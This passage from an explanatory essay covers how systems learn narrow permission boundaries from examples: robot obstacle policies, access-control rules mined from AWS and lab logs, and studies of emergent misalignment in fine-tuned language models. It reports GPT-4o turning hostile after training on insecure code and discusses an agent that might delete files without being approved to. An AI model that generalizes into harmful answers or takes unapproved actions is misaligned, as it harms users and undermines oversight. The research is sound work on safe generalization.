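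In another test, a quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight and had a limited time to reach its goal. No route satisfied every possible constraint, so a quadrotor confined to the narrowest safe set could not have completed the task. The policy that weighed probabilities averaged 0.54 violations, compared with 9.10 for one that avoided only what was certainly forbidden.

A program can even correct its hypothesis class after a robot hits an obstacle. One robot arm's program assumed there was a single box-shaped obstacle, but the arm bumped into a second one. No single box was consistent with the demonstrations, the free space the arm had crossed and the collision, so the program switched to a class with two boxes.

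### Access rules mined from logs

Organizations such as hospitals and cloud services face a version of this problem when they use logs of who used what to try to write rules that permit what people need and little more. Security researchers call unnecessary access over-privilege and missing access under-privilege. The narrowest policy lets each person repeat only their own logged requests, so it gives a new employee no access.

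More general rules refer to attributes such as a person's department or job. Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin (2018), in *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs*, found that existing methods derived overly permissive rules when a log contained only a small share of the possible requests. They proposed scoring a rule by its worst-supported part. Suppose a log shows 90 researchers entering a laboratory and none of the building's 10 visitors. The log contains 90% of the requests that the rule "everyone may enter" would allow, but none from visitors, so the rule scores zero, while "researchers may enter" scores 100%.

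The measure ignores parts below a minimum size, because otherwise a good rule could score poorly just because one researcher was on holiday. If an administrator sets the minimum above ten, however, the rules can give the visitors access. On logs from Amazon and from a computer lab at ETH Zurich, the rules found using this measure were shorter and generalized better than those of competing methods.

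In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, Sanders and Yue (2019) derived access rules from one period of Amazon Web Services audit logs and tested them on later activity, using 4.7 million events. They counted the needed access that the rules refused and the unused access that the rules allowed. Their attribute-based rules did better than role-based rules on both measures.

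The evidence that fairly narrow rules can be practical is stronger here than in a simulation, because real people made these requests while doing their jobs. But unused access may still be legitimate. An administrator may need permission to restore a backup but go a year without using it. A log can also include access that should not have been allowed, and rules mined from the log will keep allowing it. Logs of commands that people have approved for an AI agent would have the same weaknesses, and would contain more mistakes if a tired person approved everything.

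### Do trained networks generalize narrowly?

The methods so far build in caution explicitly, through a hull, a set of boxes or a penalty. Ordinary training rewards a neural network for fitting the examples without explicitly adding such caution, and many networks that behave differently on other inputs may fit those examples equally well.

Language models sometimes choose a surprisingly broad hypothesis. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. The narrower hypothesis "write insecure code" would have explained all the examples. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class, did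 not become hostile. The assistant's code was the same in both sets of examples, so what the model learned depended on what they implied about the assistant's intentions.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why the broad result is so common. Models trained on bad medical advice also tended to become harmful in general. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to penalize changes to its answers on other subjects. The general solution fitted the training examples better than the narrow one for the same size of change to the model, and small disturbances to the model damaged it less. The broad rule was in this sense the simpler one, as with Dell's French *l*.

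The penalty used the original model's answers to questions outside medicine to show the model where its new behavior should stop. Positive examples alone don't contain this information. To use such a penalty, an engineer needs a model that already behaves well elsewhere and some idea of where the new behavior might spread.

These experiments refute the assumption that a network trained on a narrow set of examples will stay within it. But the examples contained harmful behavior, which the models generalized, so the experiments don't show that a network trained on permitted acts will start doing forbidden ones. A model that generalizes just as broadly from careful, honest work might become more careful and honest on other tasks.

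But a model can have good character without knowing what it is permitted to do. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 file copies that its administrators approved. The model may become better at copying files, and perhaps more conscientious. The examples don't show whether it may delete a file, and ordinary training doesn't make it treat the absence of deletions as a prohibition. If the company wants deletion to require approval, it has to state that rule or have a separate program check each command.
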